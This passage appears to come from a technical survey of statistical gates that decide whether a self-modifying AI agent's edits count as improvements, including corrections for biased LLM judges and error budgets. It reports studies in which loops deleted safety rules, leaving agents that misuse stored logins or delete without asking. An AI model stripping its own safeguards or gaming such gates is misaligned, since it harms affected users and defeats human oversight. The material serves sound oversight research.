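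Wu and colleagues saw the same effect with a bet of 0.2. When a candidate won 55% of pairs, the average growth of the wealth was zero, but the candidate still passed 28.7% of the time within 512 pairs.

A smaller bet would help here. For a candidate that wins 62% of pairs, wealth grows fastest with a bet of 24% of the current wealth, and in the example it would reach about 2 million after 500 pairs. The developer has to choose the bet before seeing the results, but can split the starting wealth among several bets. Gao, Qi and Cui (2026), in *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees*, divide it equally among bets of 10, 25, 50 and 75%. The total is always at least a quarter of what the best of the four would have reached with all the starting wealth. In the example, the total would be about 500,000.

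### SAGE: counting losses more heavily

PACE gives wins and losses equal weight, so one lost task offsets one won task. Wang, Xia and colleagues (2026) argue in *SAGE* that breaking something that works is worse than failing to fix something that doesn't. Their gate gives each loss a weight $\lambda$ of at least 1 (here $\lambda$ is not the size of a bet) and accepts a candidate with $w$ wins and $\ell$ losses only if it meets three conditions.

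The weighted gain $w-\lambda\ell$ has to be positive. The wins also have to be statistically convincing at that weight. With a weight of $\lambda$, a candidate breaks even if it wins a share $\lambda/(1+\lambda)$ of discordant pairs, so the test calculates

$$p=\Pr\left[\text{Bin}\left(w+\ell,\ \frac{\lambda}{1+\lambda}\right)\ge w\right]$$

and requires the result to be below a preset level. $\text{Bin}$ is the number of wins in $w+\ell$ independent contests with the given chance of winning each. At a weight of 1 this is the ordinary paired test, in which 8 wins and no losses pass easily ($p$ = 0.004) but 5 wins and 3 losses do not ($p$ = 0.36). Finally, the candidate may not break more than a fixed share of the tasks that the incumbent solves.

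By the judge's verdicts, the candidate in the running example passes at a weight of 1, where a loss counts as much as a win. Its gain is no longer significant at the 5% level once a loss counts about 1.4 times as much. At a weight of 2, the weighted gain is 310 − 2 × 190 = −70, so the candidate fails. It also breaks 190 of the 1,400 tasks that the incumbent passes, or 13.6%, so a 10% cap on broken tasks would reject it at any weight.

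Wang and colleagues compared SAGE with a gate that accepts any edit that raises the score. They tested both gates on agents that edit a document of their own working methods, using five benchmarks and four language models. Under both gates, the same optimizer proposed the same number of edits and used the same number of tokens. The edits SAGE accepted broke a smaller share of already solved tasks in 19 of the 20 settings and the same share in the other. The final scores are more informative, because SAGE screens for such losses directly. They were higher with SAGE in all 20 settings, by 8.7 points on average. With DeepSeek-V4 on a set of advanced mathematics questions, the score was 48.8 with SAGE and 34.2 with the other gate.

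The significance test accounted for only 2.5 points of this benefit. A version of SAGE that compared results task by task without the test was 6.2 points better than the simple rule. The results have no error bars, so the improvement in any one setting could be partly luck, although improvement in all 20 is hard to explain by luck.

Limits on losses can also make further progress impossible. Cai and colleagues analyse a gate that requires a minimum gain on tasks the incumbent fails and limits change on tasks it solves. The gate conservatively counts all the permitted change as loss. Suppose it permits a 5% change and estimation error adds 2 points. Once the incumbent passes more than about 93% of tasks, the largest possible gain is smaller than the assumed loss plus the error. The gate then can't accept any candidate, even one that fixes every failure and breaks nothing. Measuring each candidate's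 actual losses, instead of assuming the worst, raises the pass rate at which this happens.

### What a biased judge does to these tests

The tests of PACE and SAGE used tasks with checkable answers, so they show only how well the gates resist random noise. Both gates assume that a useless change wins no more than half of the discordant pairs, and a biased judge breaks this assumption. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* measured how strongly harmless padding sways a judge's verdict, and reports 0.547 for the small Qwen3-1.7B judge and about 0.13 for the much stronger MiniMax models. A candidate that only makes answers longer could therefore win well over half of its discordant pairs.

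Suppose the example's candidate were no better than the incumbent, but the judge favoured it by 4 points. It would win about 290 discordant pairs and lose about 210. The ordinary paired test, which is designed to accept a useless change 5% of the time, would accept this one about 97% of the time. Adding tasks would bring the rate closer to 100%.

Weighting losses more heavily gives some protection. At a weight of 1.5, a candidate has to win more than 60% of discordant pairs to be accepted, and this useless one wins only 58%. But the developer has to measure the judge's bias to know how much extra weight is needed.

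The same tests are still valid on the human labels alone. The raters gave the candidate 22 wins and 18 losses. A change with no effect would do at least that well 32% of the time, so the gate keeps the incumbent. To also use the judge's other scores, the gate needs a bound that includes the correction.

### A lower bound that includes the judge's bias

The PPI++ bound in the previous section does this with a normal approximation. Lonkar uses a more cautious construction that assumes only independent samples and scores with a known minimum and maximum. The gate calculates a lower bound on the gain according to the judge, then subtracts an upper bound on the judge's bias:

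$$L=\left(\bar{g}-\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(1/a)}{N}}\right)-\left(\bar{w}+\sqrt{\frac{8\ln(1/a)}{n}}\right)$$

$\bar{g}$ is the judge's average difference on $N$ tasks, $\bar{w}$ is the average discrepancy on $n$ labelled tasks, and $a$ is the chance of error allowed for each bound. The square roots come from Hoeffding's inequality, which bounds how far an average of bounded values is likely to be from its expected value. The number under the second root is larger because discrepancies range from −2 to 2, while the judge's differences range from −1 to 1.

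$L$ can exceed the true gain only if at least one of the two bounds fails, which happens with probability at most $2a$. An upper bound on the bias is enough, because a judge that understates the gain can't cause a false acceptance.

Lonkar tested the gate in a simulation of 3,000 campaigns with ten candidates each. Each candidate was equally likely to be good, with a true gain of 25 points, or harmful, with a true loss of 10. The margin was 5 points, and the judge overstated every gain by 25 points. With 5,000 judged and 5,000 labelled samples per candidate for each ability tested, a gate without the correction accepted at least one harmful candidate in 2,997 campaigns. The corrected gate never accepted a harmful candidate, and it accepted 65.7% of the good ones. With 20,000 samples of each kind, it accepted every good candidate.

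The three campaigns in which the uncorrected gate made no mistake probably had no harmful candidates, since all ten candidates should be good in about three of 3,000 campaigns. The correction made no difference to safety when the judge overstated gains by 10 points or not at all, because harmful candidates then appeared to gain nothing or to lose, and even the uncorrected gate rejected them. Bias leads to harmful acceptances only when it is large enough to raise a harmful candidate's apparent gain above the margin.

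This simulation used no real agent, judge or human raters. The simulated scores always took their most extreme values, which makes the averages as noisy as possible. The simulation confirms that the arithmetic works when the labelled sample represents the candidate's outputs, but it doesn't show that the gate would be practical.

The cost of the gate is a serious obstacle. Suppose the developer allows a 5% chance of error overall and runs two tests, one for the main gain and one for a protected ability. Lonkar's scheme reserves part of the 5% for later candidates and gives each bound for the first one an error chance of $a$ = 0.0076. With 200 labels, the allowance for uncertainty about the bias is

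$$\sqrt{\frac{8\ln(1/0.0076)}{200}}\approx 0.44$$

or 44 points. The allowance for the judge's 2,000 scores is another 7 points. The example's lower bound is therefore (6 − 7) − (4 + 44) = −49 points. With an unbiased judge, a candidate would need a measured gain of more than 51 points to pass, even with a margin of zero.

Most of the 44-point allowance is needed only for a judge far worse than the one in the example. Hoeffding's inequality allows for discrepancies that are always 2 or −2, which would have a variance of 4, while the variance measured on the labelled tasks is about 0.2. For the same chance of error, the normal approximation gives an allowance of 7.6 points. Lonkar mentions a compromise, the empirical Bernstein bound, which uses the measured variance without assuming a normal distribution. With 200 labels it only reduces the allowance from 44 points to about 37, but with 2,000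 labels it gives 6 points, compared with 14 from Hoeffding's inequality.

Bounds of this kind also don't make a very small calibration set usable. With 30 labels on which the judge and raters never disagree, the Hoeffding allowance is 89 points even at an unadjusted 5% error level, so almost no candidate would be accepted. With a few hundred labels, the PPI++ bound is more practical.

### The rules applied to the example

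| Rule | Evidence | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Keep any rise in the judge's score | 1,520 passes against 1,400 | Accept |
| Paired test on the judge's verdicts | 310 wins, 190 losses, $p$ below 0.000001 | Accept |
| PACE with a bet of 0.5 on the judge's verdicts | Wealth reaches 20 in two-thirds of task orders | Usually accept |
| SAGE with a weight of 2 on the judge's verdicts | Weighted gain of −70 tasks | Keep the incumbent |
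| Paired test on the raters' labels | 22 wins, 18 losses, $p$ = 0.32 | Inconclusive |
| PPI++ lower bound above zero | −2.4 points | Inconclusive |
| PPI++ lower bound above a 1-point margin | −2.4 points | Inconclusive |
| Lower bound from Lonkar's formula above zero | −49 points | Inconclusive |

The choice of scores matters more here than the strictness of the test. The evidence for the candidate is significant at the one-in-a-million level using the judge's verdicts, but not even at the 30% level using the raters' labels. SAGE keeps the incumbent because of the number of losses in the judge's verdicts, not because it detects the judge's bias.

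### The cost of refusing small gains

The candidate in the example may well be 2 points better, and the gate has turned it away. With the PPI++ standard error of 2.7 points, these are the chances that different rules accept a candidate:

| True gain in points | Corrected gain above 0 | Lower bound above 0 | Lower bound above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 23% | 1% | 0.3% |
| 0 | 50% | 5% | 2% |
| 2 | 77% | 18% | 10% |
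| 6 | 99% | 72% | 59% |

Whether the stricter rules are worth using depends largely on how often the proposer's candidates are good. Suppose half its candidates gain 2 points and half lose 2. Accepting every candidate with a positive corrected gain would improve the system by about 0.5 points per candidate on average, compared with less than 0.2 for the lower-bound rule. If only one candidate in ten is good, the looser rule makes the system worse by about 0.25 points per candidate, while the lower-bound rule still improves it very slightly. The two rules do equally well when about 27% of candidates are good.

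Experiments on real loops also give mixed results. SAGE's gate led to better final systems in all 20 settings. Gao and colleagues compared several gates over 30 rounds in six settings (three benchmarks and two language models), scoring the systems by known answers or program tests. Under the simple rule of keeping any change that raised the score, 46% of accepted changes brought no improvement on held-out tasks. PACE made almost no such mistakes, but it accepted only 4 to 16% of the real improvements, compared with 38 to 60% under the simple rule. PACE ended with a lower score than the simple rule in four of the six settings.

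Gao and colleagues started each system with deliberate weaknesses, which left many real improvements to find and so favoured a permissive gate. Their gates also had results from at most 40 tasks per candidate. The final gain, averaged over the six settings, was 23.6 points under the simple rule and 22.4 under PACE. Two stricter gates accepted almost no candidates, and the system didn't improve at all under them in most settings.

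TRUST, the gate that Gao and colleagues propose, lowers the standard of proof by accepting a candidate when there is good evidence that it is less than 10 points worse than the incumbent, which amounts to a margin of −10. TRUST accepted 11 to 21% of the real improvements and ended with an average gain of 24.8 points, and only 3% of the changes it accepted brought no improvement. Part of the difference from PACE comes from how TRUST sets its threshold for each candidate. The example's candidate, with a lower bound of −2.4, would pass a gate with a margin of −3. That could be a sensible standard for a candidate that is cheaper to run than the incumbent, but each acceptance might lower the score by up to 3 points, and such losses can accumulate.

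Stricter testing can also require many more evaluations for little or no improvement in the final result. Wu and colleagues simulated a loop that tunes a program for numerical integration. A rule based on eight tasks accepted at least one useless or harmful change in 76.5% of runs, while a betting test with up to 1,024 comparisons accepted none in 2,000 runs. But the final success rate was only slightly higher with the betting test, at 77.7% compared with 75.8%, and the test used about eight times as many evaluations. On a version of the problem where the eight-task rule also accepted no useless or harmful changes, the two had the same final success rate, and the betting test used 2.7 times as many evaluations.

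ZayxShawn advises against a gate like PACE when real gains are likely to be tiny and missing one would do more harm than accepting a bad change. In that case, a developer can tolerate a higher error rate, or run more tasks and, with a learned judge, collect more human labels. Even a looser threshold should apply to the corrected gain rather than to the judge's raw scores.

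## Running the gate round after round

A gate that accepts a useless candidate 5% of the time is reasonable for a single decision, but a loop may make hundreds. If the proposer submits 100 useless candidates and their results are independent, the chance that the gate accepts at least one is

$$1-(1-0.05)^{100}=1-0.95^{100}\approx 99.4\%$$

The chance of at least one false acceptance passes one half after 14 candidates. Hardt (2015), in *The reusable holdout*, uses a cartoon about jelly beans as an example. Anyone who tests enough colours for a link with acne will eventually find one that passes at the 5% level. Testing candidates on the same tasks partly correlates their chance errors, which lowers the chance of at least one false acceptance, but the expected number of false acceptances is still five.

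Suppose instead that ten of the 100 candidates gain 2 points and the other 90 gain nothing. With the running example's 200 labels, the gate accepts a 2-point gain 18% of the time, so it would accept about 1.8 good changes and 4.5 useless ones. About 70% of the accepted changes would be useless, even though each test works as designed. Real proposers can be worse. In Hu and Tang's loops, the first rewrite of a one-sentence instruction often helped, but only 4 to 39% of later rewrites improved on the incumbent, depending on the task and model.

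### The optimizer's curse

Many loops generate several candidates per round and consider only the highest-scoring one. Because the scores are noisy, that candidate usually comes first partly through luck, and its score tends to be too high. This is called the optimizer's curse, and it occurs even if the correction for each candidate is unbiased.

Hu and Tang give a formula for its size. Let the candidates' true gains have variance $s^2$, and let each measured gain contain an independent error with variance $e^2$. The best of $K$ candidates will then appear to lead their average by $\kappa_K\sqrt{s^2+e^2}$, where $\kappa_K$ is the expected maximum of $K$ standard normal draws. Only a share $s^2/(s^2+e^2)$ of that lead is real, so luck contributes

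$$\kappa_K\,\frac{e^2}{\sqrt{s^2+e^2}}$$

For ten candidates, $\kappa_K$ is 1.54. The PPI++ standard error in the example is 2.7 points, but some of that error comes from the incumbent's results, which all ten comparisons share. In Hu and Tang's data, roughly half the variance was specific to each candidate, which would make $e$ about 1.9 points here. If the true gains have a standard deviation of 2 points, the best candidate will appear to be 4.2 points above the average of the ten, of which 2.2 points are real and 2.0 are luck. If all ten are equally good, the winner's whole lead of 2.9 points is luck. The remedy is to choose the candidate on one sample and test it on another.

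Accepted candidates also tend to be ones whose scores were too high by chance. For example, if a loose gate accepts any positive corrected gain, a single candidate that is actually 2.7 points worse than the incumbent passes 16% of the time. When it passes, its corrected gain averages +1.4 points.

Over a whole run, these errors can make up most of the reported progress. In a pre-registered study with small Qwen models, Hu and Tang's loops reused one set of tasks for every decision. The final score on that set exceeded held-out accuracy by 13 to 20 points with 16 tasks and by 1 to 5 points with 256. With a newer model and an already competent starting instruction, the reported gains on two text-classification tasks with 16 items each were 12.5 and 14.1 points, while held-out accuracy changed by −2.2 and 0.0 points.

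The overstatement is easier to measure than to prevent. Scoring the first and latest versions on 64 items the loop had never used for selection removed the average bias from the reported gain and cut its typical error from 15.5 points to 5.7. In a system that needs human raters, this would take 128 labels. The remaining error is too large to confirm a small gain, but small enough to reveal a run whose apparent progress is mostly luck.

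### Reusing the labelled tasks

Using the same 200 calibration tasks every round roughly halves the labelling, because the raters have already scored the incumbent's outputs and need to score only the candidate's. However, the incumbent may have been selected partly through luck on those tasks, and each decision also influences what the proposer writes next.

Keeping the tasks secret doesn't stop a useless candidate from eventually passing. *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI* (Lu, 2026) gives an example in which a hidden test consists of one task out of 100, and candidate number $j$ can pass only task $j$. Each candidate on its own has a 1% chance of passing. But each rejection rules out one task, so the 51st candidate has a 2% chance if the first 50 failed, and the 100th is certain to pass if all the others failed.

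In practice the leak is more gradual. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, simulated an analyst with 10,000 training examples and 10,000 holdout examples, all with random attributes and labels. The analyst kept attributes that correlated with the label in the same direction in both sets, then combined the 500 strongest into a classifier. Its accuracy on the holdout was 63%, although no classifier could do better than 50% on new data. Each check against the holdout had revealed a little about its chance correlations, and the classifier combined them. A proposer that builds on whichever edits did well on the calibration set can overfit to that set in the same way.

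Reusing the same tasks can also make a gate too strict. Once a version becomes the incumbent with a score inflated by luck, that score is harder to beat. Hu and Tang found signs of this with 16 tasks, where gains over a previously selected incumbent were overstated by 5.2 points, compared with the 9.7 that their model predicts for fresh tasks. They could not tell how many real improvements the loops rejected for this reason.

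Two methods from 2015 make reuse safer by limiting what each test reveals. In Thresholdout, by Dwork and colleagues, the analyst asks whether a result from the training data also holds on the holdout. If the training and holdout averages are close, the algorithm returns the training average, which reveals only that they agree. If they differ by more than a slightly randomised threshold, it returns the holdout average with noise added. Each such correction counts towards a fixed limit, and the algorithm stops answering once that limit is reached. The number of questions can grow exponentially with the size of the holdout, as long as the number of corrections grows more slowly than the square of its size. In a self-improvement loop, the analyst would ask whether a candidate's gain on the development tasks also appears on the audit tasks.

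*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) presents a method designed for the leaderboards of machine-learning competitions. The method publishes a new score only if a submission beats the previous best by a set margin, and otherwise repeats the old score. With a margin of 5 points, it can publish only about 20 new scores, however many submissions arrive, so competitors learn little about the hidden labels. Its worst-case error grows with the logarithm of the number of submissions, whereas the error on an ordinary leaderboard can grow with the square root. However, the method guarantees an accurate score only for the best submission so far.

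These guarantees are weak at the scale of the running example. With 2,000 tasks, 100 submissions and a 5-point margin, Blum and Hardt's theorem guarantees only that the leading score is within about 27 points of the truth. Thresholdout's proof would require about 5.5 million examples to answer 100 questions to within 5 points, even with a budget of one correction. Dwork and colleagues did not intend the constants in the proof for direct use, and in their experiment a looser setting prevented overfitting with 10,000 examples. Reusing tasks also saves fewer labels when candidates write new text than when they are classifiers. The same stored labels can be used to check every classifier's predictions, but new text needs new human scores each time, so reuse saves only the labels on the incumbent's outputs.

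### Error budgets for a whole run

Using fresh tasks for every candidate prevents the proposer from fitting old ones, but each test is still another chance for a false acceptance. To limit the total risk, the gate has to be stricter on each candidate than if it tested only one. If the developer plans 100 tests, allowing each a 0.05% chance of false acceptance keeps the total chance at or below 5%. In a loop with no planned end, the chance allowed per test has to shrink fast enough that the sum never exceeds 5%.

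Lonkar makes them proportional to $1/j^2$, where $j$ counts the candidates tested so far. Write $\alpha_j=C/j^2$ for candidate $j$, with $\alpha$ as the budget for the whole run. Because $\sum 1/j^2=\pi^2/6$,

$$\sum_{j=1}^{\infty}\frac{C}{j^2}=\frac{C\pi^2}{6}=\alpha\quad\Rightarrow\quad \alpha_j=\frac{6\alpha}{\pi^2 j^2}$$

Lonkar's gate uses two bounds for each of $R$ tests, so each bound is allowed an error chance of $3\alpha/(\pi^2j^2R)$. The chance of any false acceptance during the run is at most $\alpha$, because the probability that at least one bound fails can't exceed the sum of their error chances. This holds even if each candidate depends on earlier results, as long as the developer freezes it before drawing its fresh samples. The count $j$ never restarts, even after a rejection, a rollback or a change of strategy, because a developer could otherwise restore the full error allowance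 by declaring a new run.

With a total of 5%, the first candidate gets 3.0%, the tenth 0.03% and the hundredth 0.0003%. Lu also mentions halving the budget with every candidate, which has a finite sum too but becomes impossibly strict much sooner. The table compares the options for a run of 100 candidates with 200 labelled tasks each, assuming the example's standard error of 2.7 points and an 80% chance of detecting a real gain.

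| Rule | Error chance for the 100th candidate | Smallest detectable gain for the 100th, in points | Outputs to label | What the 5% covers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same level for every candidate, fresh tasks | 5% | 6.7 | 40,000 | Each candidate |
| Equal shares of a budget for 100 tests, fresh tasks | 0.05% | 11 | 40,000 | The run of 100 |
| Shares proportional to $1/j^2$, fresh tasks | 0.0003% | 14 | 40,000 | A run of any length |
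| Halving shares, fresh tasks | about $4\times10^{-32}$ | 34 | 40,000 | A run of any length |
| Same tasks throughout, with only accept or reject revealed | about $3\times10^{-9}$ | 18 | 20,200 | The run of 100, with up to three acceptances |

The last row applies a second method from Dwork and colleagues, which counts the possible histories. A history of 100 decisions can include at most three acceptances in 166,751 ways. If the proposer learns only these decisions, the gate can guard against every candidate that could follow from any history by dividing its 5% by about 17 million. The developer has to retire the tasks after the third acceptance. All these figures rely on a normal approximation, which is least reliable at such small probabilities, so the detectable gains for the stricter rules are probably too optimistic.

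The cautious bounds from the previous section need far more labels. By Lonkar's planning formula, about 250,000 labels are enough for the first candidate and about 720,000 for the hundredth, if the uncertainty is split evenly between judging and labelling and the candidate's true gain exceeds the margin by 5 points. Screening candidates on development data helps with either kind of bound, because only those that reach the gate use up labels and error budget.

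PACE, the betting test described earlier, keeps the 5% error level for each candidate but doesn't guarantee any level for the whole run. ZayxShawn objects that splitting the error level equally across tests requires knowing the number of tests in advance, and that an agent rarely has a stream of fresh labelled tasks. ZayxShawn's results also suggest that stricter control can miss real improvements. They include a gate that controls the false discovery rate, the expected share of accepted changes that are useless. With an error level of 1%, this gate never accepted the one planted improvement, and with only 20 tasks, it gained 41 points on average. PACE gained about 58 points under both conditions.

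This is a fair warning about strict gates with little data, but those comparisons used three random seeds, one small model and one very large improvement, so they don't show that a long run can do without an overall limit. PACE also reuses its tasks between rounds, so even its guarantee for each candidate doesn't strictly apply after the first round. ZayxShawn treats the effect of this reuse as something to test by experiment.

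Hu and Tang's whole-run comparisons also show that a strict rule can reduce the final gain. When two models classified questions, a paired test at the 5% level on 16 tasks ended 7.4 and 12.3 points below the simple keep-if-better rule. None of the rules in their pre-registered study reliably beat the simple one. On question classification, enlarging the selection set from 16 to 256 items raised the smaller model's held-out gain from 13.7 to 24.2 points, though it made no clear difference on school mathematics. A developer with a limited budget may therefore do better to test fewer candidates on more tasks than to apply a very strict rule to many candidates.

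### Small losses that add up

Even a gate that never makes a statistical error can let a system decline. If it allows a loss of 3 points on a protected ability and each accepted candidate becomes the new baseline, ten acceptances can lower that ability's score by 30 points.

The fixed reference version in Lonkar's gate keeps the total loss to 3 points. Eventually the developer may need a new reference, perhaps because the old one no longer works with current tools. Replacing it without a check would let the decline start again. Lonkar therefore requires a bridge test, which compares the new reference with the old one on fresh samples and uses its own share of the error budget. If $\epsilon$ is the tolerated loss against the current reference and $\rho_k$ is the tolerance at replacement $k$, then

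$$\text{total loss since the first reference}\ \le\ \epsilon+\sum_k\rho_k$$

With a tolerance of 3 points for candidates and three replacements at 1 point each, the system can be at most 6 points worse than the original. The losses add up like this only if every comparison uses the same measure and the same population of tasks.

Such small tolerances need many labels. At the example's variance and a 5% error level, a 1-point bridge test needs about 12,300 human-labelled tasks to give an 80% chance of passing a new reference that is exactly as good as the old one. With 200 labels, a developer can support a tolerance of 8 points. Using that tolerance for the candidates and for all three bridges would permit a total loss of 32 points, so a developer with few labels should replace the reference as rarely as possible.

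### Safeguards that disappear unnoticed

A fixed reference protects only what the tests measure. In *Masked Erosion*, Liu and Long (2026) studied a loss that tests of the current system can miss. Their agents followed four overlapping safety rules. In one environment, the rules kept an agent from using another person's login details found in its notes. For the main model, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, two of the four rules were each sufficient alone, so deleting one caused almost no observable harm while the other remained.

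The experiments covered 411 loops and ten kinds of gate. In most loops, each round tested the deletion of one rule, and the gate compared the versions with and without that rule on 40 tasks. In the login environment, a gate that required only a rise in task success accepted 48% of the deletions, mostly because of noise, and five of its six loops ended with an agent that misused logins in more than 5% of risky runs. A paired significance test accepted 4% of the deletions, and none of its six loops ended with such an agent.

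The paired test gave much less protection when a safety rule lowered task success. In a simulated operations service, agents had only three steps for each clean-up job, and one rule required them to ask the owner before deleting anything. Removing that rule actually raised task success, and the paired gate accepted its removal in 15 of 20 proposals. In a version where the rule lowered success by 15 points, all six loops kept their protection with 20 tasks per decision but lost it with 40, because the larger sample made the benefit of removing the rule detectable.

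Adding a direct check for harm helped only partly. When the gate examined 120 risky runs for each new version, no loop ended with an unsafe agent, but in five of six loops, losing one more rule would have made the agent unsafe. With the weaker Qwen3-30B model, agents from these loops misused logins in 21% of runs, compared with 0.4% for agents from the paired-test loops. Comparing new versions with the original would not necessarily have helped, because one loop's final agent misused logins in 2.5% of runs under DeepSeek, close to the original's 0%, but in 57.5% under Qwen3-30B.

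So and colleagues tested two remedies. The first keeps the safety text out of the proposer's reach. The second removes each of a candidate's remaining safeguards in turn and accepts the candidate only if it stays safe every time. The second remedy kept all the login loops safe without reducing task success, but it lowered success by 35 points in the operations service. Protecting the text lowers success less, but it requires knowing which text matters. GEPA, a widely used prompt optimizer, left every safety rule intact in three runs. In two of them, however, it rewrote the template for the notes, and the resulting agents sometimes misused logins under the weaker model.

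So and colleagues planted most of the deletions themselves and detected harm with fixed program checks. Their results show how gates respond to such deletions, but not how often ordinary proposers make them or how a learned judge would change the outcome.

### When a higher score counts as improvement

Lu sets out conditions under which a successor's higher score is evidence of real improvement. Before the test, the developer fixes the two versions, the measure, the number of tasks $m$, the required gain $\tau$ and an allowance $b$ for how much the evaluation might overstate the gain in actual use. The tasks must be fresh and independent. The gate accepts the successor only if the average paired difference satisfies

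$$\bar{Y}>\tau+b+\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(1/\delta)}{m}}$$

where $\delta$ is this test's share of the run's error budget. Tests of rejected candidates count towards that budget too.

For the running example's 2,000 judged tasks and a $\delta$ of 5%, the square-root term is 5.5 points. The judge's 6-point gain therefore passes if $\tau$ and $b$ are both zero, but allowing 4 points for the judge's bias raises the requirement to 9.5 points. If this is one of 100 tests that split $\delta$ equally, the square-root term alone is 8.7 points, and the candidate fails even with a perfect judge.

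Judging more tasks reduces only the square root term, and the developer can't determine $b$ from the scores that the gate is testing. Human labels on the candidate's own outputs can put a limit on the part of $b$ that comes from the judge, but the developer has to justify separately that the test tasks resemble those the system will face in use. Labels from earlier candidates would be much cheaper, but Lonkar accepts them only with a separate argument that the judge's measured bias applies to every candidate the proposer might write.

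## When a correction does not fit a new candidate

A correction can become outdated even if the judge never changes. Labels on the incumbent's outputs measure how the judge scores the incumbent's style and typical mistakes, but a new candidate may have a different style and make different mistakes.

Suppose the developer in the running example has human labels only for the incumbent. The judge passes 70% of its outputs and the raters pass 60%, so the judge overstates the incumbent's score by 10 points. The candidate tends to write longer answers, and the judge is more lenient with those:

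| | Short answers | Long answers | Overall bias, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge's bias on this kind, in points | 8 | 16 | |
| Incumbent's outputs | 75% | 25% | 10 |
| Candidate's outputs | 25% | 75% | 14 |

Subtracting 10 points from both scores gives 60% for the incumbent and 66% for the candidate. The gain is still 6 points because both scores moved by the same amount. But the candidate's true score is 76 − 14 = 62%, so the real gain is 2 points.

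Using a separate correction for each length would solve this. The incumbent's labels show a bias of 8 points on short answers and 16 on long ones, and applying these figures to the candidate's mix of lengths gives the right total of 14. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* suggests something similar, estimating the judge's error rates separately for short and long answers. But 200 labels on the incumbent include only about 50 long answers, of which perhaps 20 are wrong. The judge's pass rate on those 20 would have a standard error of about 11 points. The correction also works only if the judge overstates the candidate's long answers as much as the incumbent's. If the incumbent writes at length only when a question needs it and the candidate pads everything, the judge might overstate the candidate's long answers by 20 points instead of 16, leaving 3 points of bias in the corrected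 gain.

Studies disagree about how much current judges favour longer answers. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) found this bias in all five 2026 language-model judges it tested. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) found almost none in 21 judges on MT-Bench, a set of chat questions, but warns that it used only one rubric and one measure of length difference. In *Judging the Judges* (2026), three judges preferred padded answers, Claude preferred the shorter versions and GPT-4o was nearly neutral. With a judge like Claude, the reused correction could make the wordy candidate look worse than it is. Developers therefore have to test their own judge. Length is also only one of many features that a rewrite can change.

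### When error rates carry over

The argument for reusing a correction relies on the Rogan–Gladen estimator, which still works when the share of right answers changes, as long as the judge's error rates stay the same. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* shows this in a simulation where half of the new answers were right and the share of right answers in the calibration set ranged from 25% to 75%. Rogan–Gladen remained unbiased throughout, while PPI was biased whenever the two shares differed.

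A better candidate changes the share of right answers by definition, so this robustness is valuable in a self-improvement loop. But the candidate's pass rate of 76% fits both unchanged error rates (90% of right answers passed and 40% of wrong ones) and a more lenient judge, and each case favours a different correction:

| | Same error rates as for the incumbent | Judge passes 53% of the candidate's wrong answers |
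|---|---|---|
| Candidate's true accuracy | 72% | 62% |
| True gain, in points | 12 | 2 |
| Gain after subtracting the incumbent's bias | 6 | 6 |
| Gain from Rogan–Gladen with the incumbent's error rates | 12 | 12 |

The Rogan–Gladen estimate is exactly right in the first case but 10 points too high in the second. Simple subtraction is wrong in both cases, but by only 4 points in the second.

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* justifies its assumption by noting that developers usually keep the same judge and judge prompt. The answers being judged can still change, and the paper acknowledges that length, style or the type of prompt could break the assumption. Two results described earlier suggest that it often fails. Rajput and colleagues found that the same judge accepted far more of a stronger model's wrong answers, and Li found that carrying error rates from one version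 of an agent to the next raised the average error about fivefold.

*Testing-Driven Reliability Audit of Trajectory-Based Early Outcome Prediction for LLM Agents* (2026) studied programs that predict partway through a task whether an agent will succeed. It adjusted the predictions for each model's actual success rate, which should remove the error if only the mix of successes and failures had changed. For failure predictions, the error across all models fell from 0.106 to 0.042, but the spread between individual models stayed at 0.158. These programs forecast outcomes rather than judge finished work, so the result is only indirect evidence about judges.

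### Why a shared correction magnifies the mismatch

Fiedler derived the error that results from applying one version's error rates to another. Let $\theta_c$ be the candidate's true accuracy, $q_1$ the share of right answers that the judge passes and $q_0$ the share of wrong answers that it fails. With error rates from the incumbent, the Rogan–Gladen estimate of the candidate's accuracy is off by

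$$\text{bias}=\frac{\theta_c\,(q_{1,c}-q_{1,\text{inc}})-(1-\theta_c)(q_{0,c}-q_{0,\text{inc}})}{J_{\text{inc}}}$$

where $J$ is Youden's J. The numerator is the change in the candidate's pass rate caused by the judge treating its answers differently. In the second case above, the judge fails 47% of wrong answers instead of 60%, which adds 0.38 × 0.13, or about 5 points, to the pass rate. Dividing by a J of 0.5 turns this into a 10-point error. With a J of 0.2, the same mismatch would produce an error of 25 points.

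For a comparison between two versions, the formula becomes even simpler. If both use the same error rates, most of the correction cancels and the corrected gain is

$$\hat{\Delta}_{\text{shared}}=\frac{\hat{p}_c-\hat{p}_{\text{inc}}}{\hat{J}}$$

where $\hat{p}$ is a version's pass rate. The correction only enlarges the gap that the judge reported. If the judge is better than chance but ranks the two versions in the wrong order, the shared correction keeps that order and makes the gap look bigger.

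Switching to PPI++ doesn't avoid this problem. Fiedler shows that if PPI++ uses labels from one version to estimate another's accuracy, the weight on the judge's scores must be $1/J$ to remove the bias, which turns PPI++ into Rogan–Gladen. The usual weight avoids this bias only when the labels come from the version being scored.

Fiedler then simulated two models whose true accuracies differed by 5 points. When J was 0.3 for the first model and 0.6 for the second, the shared correction had a larger average error than the raw scores, and its 95% intervals contained the true gap less often. Even a 0.05 difference in J made the shared correction's intervals unreliable at moderate levels of judge quality. PPI++ with labels from both models kept close to 95% coverage throughout, but this is a best-case result because the simulations met all of PPI++'s assumptions.

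### Fiedler's test on exam questions

The earlier biology comparison was part of a larger experiment on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark covering many subjects. Qwen 2.5 7B was the incumbent, with existing labels, and Gemma 3 12B was a challenger with none. Two judges, Mistral Large and Gemma 4 31B, read each model's reasoning with the final answer letter removed and decided whether it led to the right answer. The experiment used a third of the questions for calibration and the rest for testing.

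This table shows Gemma 3's lead over Qwen in percentage points, so a negative number means Gemma is behind. The results in the last column are based on the same total number of labels as the shared correction, but with the labels divided between the two models.

| Subject and judge | J on Qwen's answers | J on Gemma's answers | True lead | Raw scores | Shared correction | PPI++ with labels from both |
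|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
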